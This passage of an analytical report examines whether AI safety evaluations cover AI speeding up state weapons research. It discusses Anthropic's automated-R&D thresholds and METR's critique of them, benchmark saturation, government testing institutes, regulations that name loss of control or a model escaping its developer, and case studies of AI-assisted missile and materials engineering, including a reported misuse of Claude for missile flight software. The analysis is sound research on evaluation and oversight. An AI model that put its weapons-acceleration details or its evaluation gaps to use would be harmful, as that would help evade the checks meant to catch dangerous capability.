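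The same staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent, or a doubling. If the threshold had applied to researchers' productivity, the reading that Anthropic rejected in April, at least half of the staff would already have met it by their own estimates.

All of this evidence came from software and AI research. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and found fairly steady progress, but had low confidence in that finding. It offered no separate evidence about weapons development.

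### METR's review

In May 2026, the evaluation group METR published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but called the company's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement largely on its own testing of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

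Many of METR's criticisms concerned the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so people who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 49 per cent would have given the same answer. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent. It also thought the wording might have nudged people towards low answers, since Anthropic introduced the survey as a main input to a safety decision and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's earlier trials with software developers had also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

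Five of the 16 respondents had not initially chosen the lowest answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question again, so the original version of METR's review objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 per cent, some after a follow-up, and one person who had not directly answered.

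METR also raised objections that better surveys would not have answered, and these matter more for weapons research. Anthropic had mostly asked whether a model could fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that progress might become massively faster if a model did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people still chose the direction of the research. Likewise, a model could help the missile laboratory finish its missile sooner without replacing all 500 engineers.

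METR also wanted an explicit argument that automated AI research would pose risks earlier than automated research in other dangerous fields. Its examples were cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it did not mention conventional weapons. Anthropic could have compared models with human experts in several fields, run uplift trials, or asked experts to try automating their own work. Where models were still very weak, simple benchmark results might have been enough. METR thought the proxy was probably correct, but it had not investigated the claim deeply because it lacked expertise in the other fields.

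Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but made no redactions. METR says it wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. In this case the arrangement did not prevent the publication of a fairly damaging assessment.

### Why confidence fell by August

Anthropic's next major assessment of the question was its Risk Report of August 2026. By then, Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production systems (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It also judged that its models could not yet replace its whole research staff, and so concluded that they had met neither condition.

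The company was less sure of this than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted its explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once a model solves almost everything in a test, a better model gets almost the same score, so the test can no longer show how far models are from the threshold. This had begun by February, and the models had improved a lot since.

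Models still had room to improve on one newer test, CoBench. According to Mowshowitz, it consists of problems that arose inside Anthropic and that the company had already solved, excluding those its Mythos Preview model handled reliably. The model must find each problem's root cause. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 per cent would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, and "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release, scored 62.8 per cent. Since a newer model did worse than an older one, differences of a few points probably don't mean much.

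In the August report, Anthropic's worst case, which lies beyond the threshold, is a year in which automated research increases effective scale by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. At the policy's illustrative baseline of 9 times a year, that is between a little over three and about ten and a half normal years of progress in one. Anthropic regards even a doubling of the normal pace as a possible early warning. In a later assessment of its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic still described the risk from automated AI research as "low", compared with "very low" in February, and said that the model's effect on its internal progress was in line with current trends.

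Anthropic had also started to look at other fields, which is closer to what METR had asked for. Mowshowitz reports that it checked robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors, weapons development, neurotechnology and nanotechnology. The evidence was thin. The robotics estimate, that AI had sped up research by 10 per cent, came from a single interviewee. In biotechnology, physical bottlenecks had so far kept language models from shortening the development cycle much. Mowshowitz summarised the remaining fields, including weapons development, as mostly too early, "but the amount of too early is historically low".

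### Does AI research come first?

The proxy makes a claim about order. Let *t*(AI) be the date when models can dramatically accelerate AI research, and *t*(*f*) the date when they can do the same in another dangerous field *f*. A negative result in AI research is reassuring about the other fields only if

*t*(AI) ≤ *t*(*f*) for every dangerous field *f*.

The condition fails if it has a single exception. This makes it hard to meet in weapons development, which includes fields as different as software, aerodynamics and explosives.

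There are still good reasons to expect AI research to come first. Much of it is writing code and running experiments on computers, and models are very good at code. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. The people who build the models also do AI research, so they notice what the models get wrong and can train the next ones to do better. Missile engineering has fewer of these advantages, because its data is secret and engineers have to wait for time on a test range. The robotics and biotechnology estimates, so far as they can be trusted, also suggest that AI research will come first.

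Mowshowitz also expects other fields to lag behind AI, except perhaps narrow ones such as mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof quickly and easily. Solutions to some weapons problems are also easy to check. For example, engineers can test guidance software in a simulator. A model might automate this kind of work before it could run an AI laboratory.

The replacement condition makes this more likely because it is so strict. A model has to be able to replace every researcher at Anthropic, including the senior ones who decide what is worth trying. The staff surveyed in February found Opus 4.6 weakest at ambiguous tasks and at setting priorities. A weapons programme may not need a model to do either, since its managers set the priorities and a specification states the missile's required range. A model that is weak at AI research could still be very useful for missile engineering,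 and Anthropic's tests would show only the weakness in AI research.

Where weapons work depends on physical trials, the proxy is likely to err in the other direction. Failed and aborted tests delayed Dark Eagle by years. Better software might have prevented some of that delay, but the Army would still have had to flight-test the missile. Models could transform AI research well before they made much difference to such a schedule, so a developer relying on the proxy would raise the alarm early, which is a much less serious mistake than raising it late.

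Even if AI research does come first, the warning could be short. Suppose that after models transform AI research, it takes another two years of progress at the ordinary pace before they can transform missile engineering. If AI progress is twice as fast by then, the gap shrinks to one year, and if it is ten times as fast, to less than three months. Anthropic concentrates on AI research because it could make the other threats develop very quickly, which is also a reason to start designing tests for weapons capabilities before models reach the AI threshold. Such tests need specialists and probably secret data, and arranging access to either could easily take longer than three months.

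The comparison that METR asked for could be extended to weapons without waiting for a missile programme to finish. Researchers could give successive models and human specialists sets of AI research and missile engineering tasks, and see in which field the models match the specialists first. Anthropic's drone-software tests of September 2026 already provide some scores for weapons work.

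## What government testing institutes cover

Government testing institutes seem well placed to measure how much a model would help a missile laboratory, because governments can call on weapons specialists and secret data far more easily than AI companies can. The British and American institutes already test models before release, but their published work mostly covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and the abilities of Chinese models. A US taskforce listed conventional military capabilities among its subjects in 2024, but no public results on them seem to have followed.

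### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it in 2025, saying the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The AI Security Institute's research agenda includes cyber misuse, criminal misuse, human influence, the resilience of society and "dual-use science", meaning scientific ability that can serve harmful as well as peaceful ends. *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, also lists autonomous systems. The institute says it chooses risks that could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security, and that the list may change. These criteria are not limited to risks from amateurs, so a sudden doubling in the speed of a foreign missile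 programme could meet them.

Dual-use science is the most likely place for such work, since missiles depend on chemistry and materials research. But the institute describes the danger there as misuse, a term few governments would apply to their own defence research.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website featured studies of persuasion and hacking. One found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. The institute does not appear to have published a similar figure for weapons engineering, which would be useful because a state laboratory that cannot access a closed model can use an open one.

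### The US centre

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, the latest name reflects the federal government's decision to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

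CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for other subjects, but "demonstrable" is more of an obstacle, for the same reason as OpenAI's measurability criterion.

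The centre also assesses the AI of rival countries. In 2026 it evaluated two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The US government thus measures another state's technical progress, but only by testing that state's own models. A Chinese missile engineer could also be using an American model, as Anthropic's disclosures in September suggested.

Some of the centre's testing is secret, even though its remit refers to unclassified work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests would take place in classified environments. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, and developers frequently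 supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The public record is therefore incomplete, and weapons engineering may be tested even though the record does not mention it.

One secret testing programme has been described publicly. In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, required several departments to build a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed its threshold. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. A model that excelled at missile aerodynamics but had only mediocre hacking ability would not qualify under the order's wording.

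In November 2026 the centre also opened a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February 2027. CSIS had already urged the centre to help develop tests comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. CSIS counts a capability as significantly dangerous if it gives more people the means to cause a harm or makes the harm substantially faster to cause, which would include speeding up work at an established laboratory. It concedes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce military systems or advanced laboratories, and wants evaluators to state that limitation alongside the scores.

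### The taskforce that listed conventional weapons

The clearest official mention of conventional weapons came on 20 November 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The group was to coordinate research and tests in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". Its founding members included the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of the department's national laboratories. They planned to design new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments.

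The announcement does not specify whose military capabilities the taskforce would examine. It gives two aims, to keep America ahead in AI and to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. For the first aim, testers might measure how much a US model would help an American missile laboratory, and for the second, how much it would help a foreign one. The tests could be almost identical, but officials would record a large speed-up as a benefit in the first case and a danger in the second.

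The taskforce continued after the administration that created it left office. In May 2026 NIST said the taskforce now had participants from more than ten agencies, and ExecutiveGov reported that these participants could take part in the centre's evaluations. But the taskforce had been carrying out a 2024 presidential memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June. The new memorandum does not mention the taskforce, so it neither abolishes the group nor gives it a new role.

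NIST's recent announcements about the centre's work include the DeepSeek evaluation, a joint exercise with the British institute, and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. None appears to concern conventional weapons. The military part of the taskforce's work may have lapsed, may never have started, or may be going on in secret.

### Risks named in European and Californian rules

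Legislation could require developers to examine state weapons work even if testing institutes did not, but the two best-known sets of rules for frontier models only partly require this.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting developers' duties under the EU's AI Act. It names four severe risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The first category covers models that make such weapons easier for beginners to obtain or increase the impact malicious actors could achieve. It could therefore include a state's secret biological weapons programme, but not a conventional missile.

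Signatories must also look for other risks to public safety or to society as a whole. A developer could use this provision to add the acceleration of conventional weapons research to its list, but it would have to make the case itself, and that case could easily fail under criteria like OpenAI's.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

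- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The first item is not limited to amateurs, so help for a foreign government's nuclear programme could qualify. Help with a conventional missile would not qualify, even if the missile later killed far more than 50 people. Military exemptions narrow both regimes further. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and California excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

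*Mind the Gap* (2024), which predates both texts, similarly argued that the debate had largely avoided dangers to national security beyond chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It focused on the use of AI in military intelligence, surveillance and targeting, so even this criticism does not cover weapons design.

### Military use in international reports

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks in a similar way. Its chapters on malicious use cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Other chapters cover unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. None of these headings covers a state's conventional weapons research.

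*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, is more explicit about what it omits. It calls military applications "an important part of AI safety governance" but says that it will not examine them, in keeping with its research focus. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the project, and the contributors included Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. A report that needs so many countries and companies to cooperate may be easier to write if it leaves out military matters, although this one does not give that as a reason.

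The report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators for matters such as testing, incident reporting and accountability. Because the assessment excludes military uses, a country could do well while having no way to notice that AI was transforming its own weapons laboratories or a neighbour's.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, published with the Future of Life Institute in 2026, has a broader scope that includes military decision-making and nuclear stability. It recommends that governments watch for signs of "AI-enabled R&D automation" and be able to check claims about AI without relying entirely on AI companies. A government that followed this advice would have most of what it needed to study the acceleration of military research, if it chose to look for automation in weapons laboratories.

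### Why the public tests leave it out

The institutes have not said why conventional weapons research is missing from their published tests. At least four explanations are plausible, and the documents support some much better than others.

Government testing institutes have limited powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. The American scheme is voluntary too. These limits could stop an institute from getting hold of a model, but they do not explain why an institute that has the model tests it on hacking and not on missile design, which neither institute's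 remit forbids. Perhaps institutes that rely on goodwill avoid subjects that companies find awkward, but this is only an inference.

A shortage of weapons expertise is less plausible. The British institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the cooperation with defence science agencies as close. The US taskforce brought in the Pentagon and ten national laboratories. These governments plainly have the specialists, but there is no public evidence about whether the laboratories can spare them from their own programmes.

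Government secrecy about AI testing is well documented. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary testing framework required by its June order by the August deadline, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A government would probably be at least as secretive about measurements of weapons work.

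But the existence of such measurements is an inference. The only classified benchmark that has been publicly described covers cyber capabilities. The June memorandum gives the inference some indirect support, because it orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise analysis of foreign AI and its uses where they threaten US security. Analysts following that order might well study how AI affects a rival's weapons programme, but they would be unlikely to tell the public.

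### The government as tester and customer

The remaining explanation is that the government doing the testing also wants the capability. This desire is thoroughly documented, at least in the United States. The memorandum of June 2026 calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay" and for "technological overmatch", or clear superiority over rivals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give the armed forces the best AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change from the previous policy as a decisive shift from caution to speed.

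Some of the agencies that assess AI for risks also help the government develop or use it for national security. The Energy Department joined the taskforce to look for risks, but under the memorandum it must also develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission, its programme for applying AI to science. The NSA's director judges which models cross the secret cyber threshold and also helps to write the methods for testing AI that the military will use. According to the memorandum, military AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but a model with all these qualities could still speed up an arms race.

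Even the civilian testing centre has a stake in American success. In March, a NIST (2026) presentation listed promoting the adoption of US AI and tracking competition with China among the centre's focus areas. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move closer to the president's AI advisers. The president had just put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of coordinating efforts to maintain the country's lead in AI.

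No document says that officials left weapons research out of the public tests because they wanted to speed it up. This motive is inferred, and it would not necessarily stop them from measuring a model's effect on weapons research. A government that hopes a model will speed up its laboratories has good reason to measure the gain, but much less reason to publish the result or set a score that would lead to restrictions. It would have more reason to want restrictions if the model could speed up a rival's laboratories. The motive therefore explains the absence of a public threshold better than a complete absence of tests. There is less evidence of a conflict of interest in Britain, and it consists mainly of the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory.

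*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argued that accepting lower safety standards to speed up military adoption of AI could leave the United States weaker against China. It addresses the safety of AI systems that the military uses, but in weapons research, too, the government would be judging the risks of something it was eager to have.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for cyber testing and decides which models meet it. It recommends adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI developers for money. This would be a sensible check on a cyber benchmark but a weaker one on tests of weapons engineering, because Lincoln Laboratory develops military technology for the Pentagon and could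 benefit from the speed-up it was assessing. A suitable assessor would need security clearance and weapons expertise without having the military as its main customer, and few organisations meet all three conditions.

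## How AI speeds up weapons research and engineering

Missile engineers do much of their work at a computer, where they compare designs, simulate them, write software and search old reports. AI can make some of these tasks thousands of times faster, but there is little public evidence on how much sooner a laboratory finishes a missile as a result. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that there were still "very few measurements" of AI's impact on science of any kind.

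The table lists five routes by which AI can save time, and the physical work that each leaves to people.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | What remains physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching many candidate solutions | A precise problem and an automatic check | Candidates that pass the check | Building and testing the winner, unless the problem is purely mathematical |
| Replacing slow simulations | Results of earlier simulations and measurements | Fast estimates of how a design will behave | Experiments to confirm the estimates |
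| Finding materials | Known compounds and their properties | A ranked list of new candidates | Making samples, testing them and producing the material in quantity |
| Writing and verifying software | A specification, existing code and a simulator | Code and test results | Trials on the real equipment |
| Joining knowledge across fields | Papers, reports and old test records | Suggested explanations and combinations of ideas | The experiment that shows whether the idea works |

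### Thousands of cheap attempts

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number can take impractically long, but checking a proposed answer takes only one multiplication. When solutions are easy to check, an AI system can generate candidates, a program can test them, and the system can use the best ones to generate the next batch.

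Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) made an economic argument from this in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, which they wrote at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. (Pruet was also the first author of the OpenAI paper, so the two papers are not independent.) They imagined half a dozen mathematicians from different fields, each paid $20,000 a month, looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which could break widely used codes. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars, while an AI system could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

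On these figures, a year of the team's salaries comes to 6 × 12 × $20,000 = $1.44 million. If a thousand AI attempts cost $300, each costs 30 cents, and the team's salaries would pay for 4.8 million of them. If the team's idea has a 1 in 100 chance of working, the AI system would be better value as long as each of its attempts had a better than 1 in 480 million chance of working.

The advantage depends heavily on the cost of checking. If each attempt costs *g* to generate and *v* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a solution is

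(*g* + *v*) / *p*.

The argument works when *v* is close to zero. The next table keeps the team's budget and its 1 in 100 chance the same, but raises the cost of an attempt to two illustrative values.

| Cost of generating and checking one attempt | Attempts for $1.44 million | Chance each attempt needs to match the team |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 (a quick calculation) | 4.8 million | 1 in 480 million |
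| $1,000 (a long simulation) | 1,440 | 1 in 144,000 |
| $100,000 (a laboratory experiment) | About 14 | 1 in 1,440 |

A model can succeed in the top row even with terrible ideas. It might also beat the team in the bottom row, but it would need good ideas.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts differ from each other. A model that produces a thousand variations on one wrong idea has in effect made one attempt. If the solution is beyond the model's abilities, *p* is zero and no number of attempts will help. Generous and colleagues concede that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could discover, and conclude that the national laboratories should run the experiment at scale. The logic seems right to me, since the experiment is cheap compared with the programmes it might overturn.

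The automatic check has to be reliable too. If it wrongly passed one bad solution in 100,000, 4.8 million attempts would leave 48 false solutions for specialists to examine. The cost comparison also leaves out the cost of the experts who define the problem and build the check.

Besides code-breaking, the Los Alamos paper gives the design of explosive charges and the identification of undersea vehicles as examples of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A computer can fully verify a solution only in code-breaking. A new method of identifying submarines might work perfectly on recorded data but fail in a different sea. For most weapons problems, the easy check is a test in simulation, and its value depends on how accurate the simulation is.

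### Learned approximations

A conventional simulation of a missile in flight divides the surrounding air into small cells and solves the equations of physics for each cell at each time step. This can take days on a large computer. Engineers can instead train a model on the results of many such simulations. The model can then estimate the result for a given shape and set of flight conditions almost instantly. Its estimates are most reliable for designs similar to those in the training data, which makes it less useful to a laboratory that wants a new kind of design.

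To show how far AI has upset expectations, Generous and colleagues extended the trends an analyst would have seen in 2010 or 2015. They treated weather forecasting as representative of the complex simulations behind modern weapons. FourCastNet, a learned weather model, was reported to run 45,000 times faster than conventional methods. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would not have achieved this speed-up until 2045.

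The arithmetic is correct, since a factor of 45,000 is about 15.5 doublings, which take about 23 years, and FourCastNet appeared in 2022. But FourCastNet was trained on decades of weather records that meteorologists had reconstructed with conventional physics models, so the slow method had to come first. Forecasters can also compare a prediction with the real weather every day, while a missile laboratory may get only a few test flights a year.

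The paper's example from biology is stronger. In CASP, a regular competition, teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016, or roughly 0.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 80 per cent in about 2075. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model, came close to experimental accuracy in 2020. Because entrants cannot see the answers, the results do measure a sudden advance, although a line through two points is a crude forecast of what would have happened without AlphaFold.

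Neither example shows a whole field moving at the new speed. A protein's shape is one of many things a drug developer needs to know, and trials in patients take as long as they did before. The same limit applies to engineering. If a task takes up a share *f* of a project and AI makes that task *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose simulation takes a fifth of a four-year missile project. Making the simulation 45,000 times faster would cut the project to about 3.2 years, which is 1.25 times faster overall. Even instantaneous simulation would save hardly any more time.

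This formula can understate the benefit, because a fast simulation also lets engineers examine thousands of designs they would never have had time to consider, and perhaps discard a bad one before building it. The formula could also overstate the benefit. Pruet and colleagues quote a warning by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan that better predictions from incorrect theories might keep researchers using those theories for longer.

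### New materials

Generous and colleagues' remaining example looks the most impressive. An AI project identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken researchers 160 years at their previous rate of about 2,500 a year. Generous and colleagues count this among the advances that should worry defence planners because better materials matter for hypersonic missiles, tank armour and stealth.

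"Stable" here means that, according to a calculation, the compound should not break down into other compounds. It may never have been made, there may be no known way to make it, and it may have no use. The figure matches the output of GNoME, a Google DeepMind project published in 2023. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. The list may still have value, since a laboratory might need only one good entry, but predicting 160 years' worth of compounds does not amount to 160 years of progress in materials science.

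Robots can shorten some of the physical work that follows. Xinhua's *As AI moves deeper into scientific research, experts weigh its promise, limits* (2026) describes a system at Peking University in which an AI model proposes recipes for solar cells, 11 robotic workstations build them, and the results go back into the model. The team has made 50,000 cells this way. Solar cells suit the method because they are small and quick to test. A heat shield has to survive extreme temperatures at close to full size, so robotic workstations will not produce thousands of them.

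Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also describes a materials simulator from a Shanghai Jiao Tong University institute. Its project leader says it helps researchers find directions worth testing by experiment. Microsoft's chief executive has a more ambitious goal of compressing 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Pruet and colleagues reported early promise but no confirmed breakthrough from AI in work on superconductors, which could make submarines easier to detect.

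### Software and scattered knowledge

Software is the part of weapons engineering closest to what AI models already do well. The clearest public account of AI being used this way concerns a small group, not a state laboratory. Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, drew attention to Anthropic's description of a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude "in place of human software engineers" to write flight-control software for missiles. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They also used the model to run a simulated flight.

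This is evidence that a model can do the work, but it doesn't show how much time the model saved, because nobody knows how long the group would have taken without it. The 500 engineers at the missile laboratory already have colleagues who write such software. A model would save those colleagues time and perhaps allow more thorough testing, since it can write and run test cases all night. A simulator catches mistakes in the code's logic, but it can't reveal that a sensor behaves differently in a hot, vibrating missile unless the simulator's programmers already knew that, so the laboratory still needs to run trials on the real equipment.

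The benefit of using AI to combine knowledge across fields is harder to measure. Generous and colleagues cite a study by Sourati and Evans of how discoveries spread through networks of researchers. Important materials innovations took over 50 per cent longer to discover on average when several human connections separated the people who held the necessary ideas, and in some cases the delay was more than a decade. A model trained on the literature of both fields could suggest how to combine those ideas immediately.

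The Los Alamos paper's claim that AI does not suffer from these limits of familiarity is too strong for weapons work, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret and some of it exists only on paper. The US Energy Department has proposed a system that would turn old reports, images and drawings into searchable data that engineers could use in simulations, and link them to the results of historic tests, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). This could save a laboratory months of rediscovering what its own staff learned decades ago. Secrecy rules would still determine which archives the system could read.

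### The five-month test vehicle

The most detailed American claim of acceleration concerns Aires Tide, an 11-foot-tall, cone-shaped test vehicle meant to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, a process that would normally take about two years.

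The project leader, Daniel Turner, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected an AI system to its existing simulation tools. An engineer might ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without overheating, and the system would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Engineers had previously set up each run by hand. AI also helped decide where sensors and other components should go.

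The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, called the vehicle "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing" (NNSA, 2026). Sandia's dates imply a smaller speed-up of 4.8 times, from 24 months to five. If the usual 24 months include a flight, the speed-up is only a little over three times, because the drop tests took place in May, after the five months had ended. The NNSA may have been comparing manufacturing alone, which would explain the difference.

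The use of 3D printing is the larger obstacle to measuring how much time AI saved. The team printed the vehicle's body as seven nested pieces, all at once, in less than six days. Turner said standard methods would have taken "forever". The announcements do not separate the time saved by AI from the time saved by 3D printing, and no second team designed the same vehicle without AI.

Aires Tide was also an easier project than a weapon. Sandia National Laboratories describes it as a concept demonstrator that is not meant for production. The team dropped half-scale versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet, which is much gentler than re-entry from space. Another Sandia project suggests how much time a relaxed specification can save. According to Sandia's *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, a test for the future W93 warhead flew within about 18 months of being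 funded, partly because the vehicle did not have to resemble the weapon that will enter service. Aires Tide's five months would be 3.6 times as fast, although the two tests were quite different.

Aires Tide is best graded as "reported by the programme". Some acceleration is very likely, and a factor of three would matter a great deal if the laboratories could repeat it on a real weapon. Turner says one difficulty was getting the laboratories to share their design files, which might hold them back.

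### Paperwork, ambitions and a Chinese bearing

The US Air Force reports a large time saving on a more routine task, writing the test plans and hazard analyses required before an aircraft flies. Cloys, in *From weeks to minutes*, describes an AI tool that produces first drafts. One tester, of more than 800 people trying the tool, used it to draft a set of test measures in under two hours, down from more than 20. Engineers must still review and correct the draft, but the Air Force does not report how long that takes. If it took six hours, the speed-up would be about 2.5 times instead of 10. The reported times, too, come from the programme itself.

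Most of the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme, is still aspirational. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counted seven of the mission's 26 challenges as focused on nuclear weapons and national security. One would speed up the handover from nuclear weapon designers to producers, and another would automate parts of running experiments. The NNSA has stated the aim as "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines". The mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), but that number doesn't measure how much time they save.

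The Washington Times (2025) reported written answers in which a nominee for a senior NNSA post said the agency was using AI to help modernise every current warhead, including in materials discovery, design and manufacturing. The nominee did not estimate how much time this saved. However, Herbert Lin of Stanford University told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers". Weapons laboratories have used computers to save time since the 1940s, and some of what they now call AI continues that work.

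The evidence that AI has sped up Chinese weapons development is weaker than the headlines suggest. A claim that AI has cut development cycles from years to months seems to go back to a South China Morning Post article of May 2026. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed*, a Mexican university's summary of the article, shows that the underlying study was about bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly. Researchers at Chongqing University built a tool called ChatBearing, which combines language models with calculation software and a database of existing bearings. It cut the time to design a bearing from several hours to under three minutes. They tried it on helicopter and wind-turbine gearboxes and on electric vehicles.

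This comes closer to a measurement than most of the American claims because it compares the same small task with and without AI, though the tool's developers made the comparison themselves. The task is also only a small part of a weapons development cycle. Suppose a missile programme has to design 100 bearings and saves three hours on each. The total saving is 300 hours, which is 36 minutes of work for a team of 500 engineers. The same summary adds that language models are largely unavailable on China's classified weapons networks, which are cut off from the internet, so most such experiments remain exploratory.

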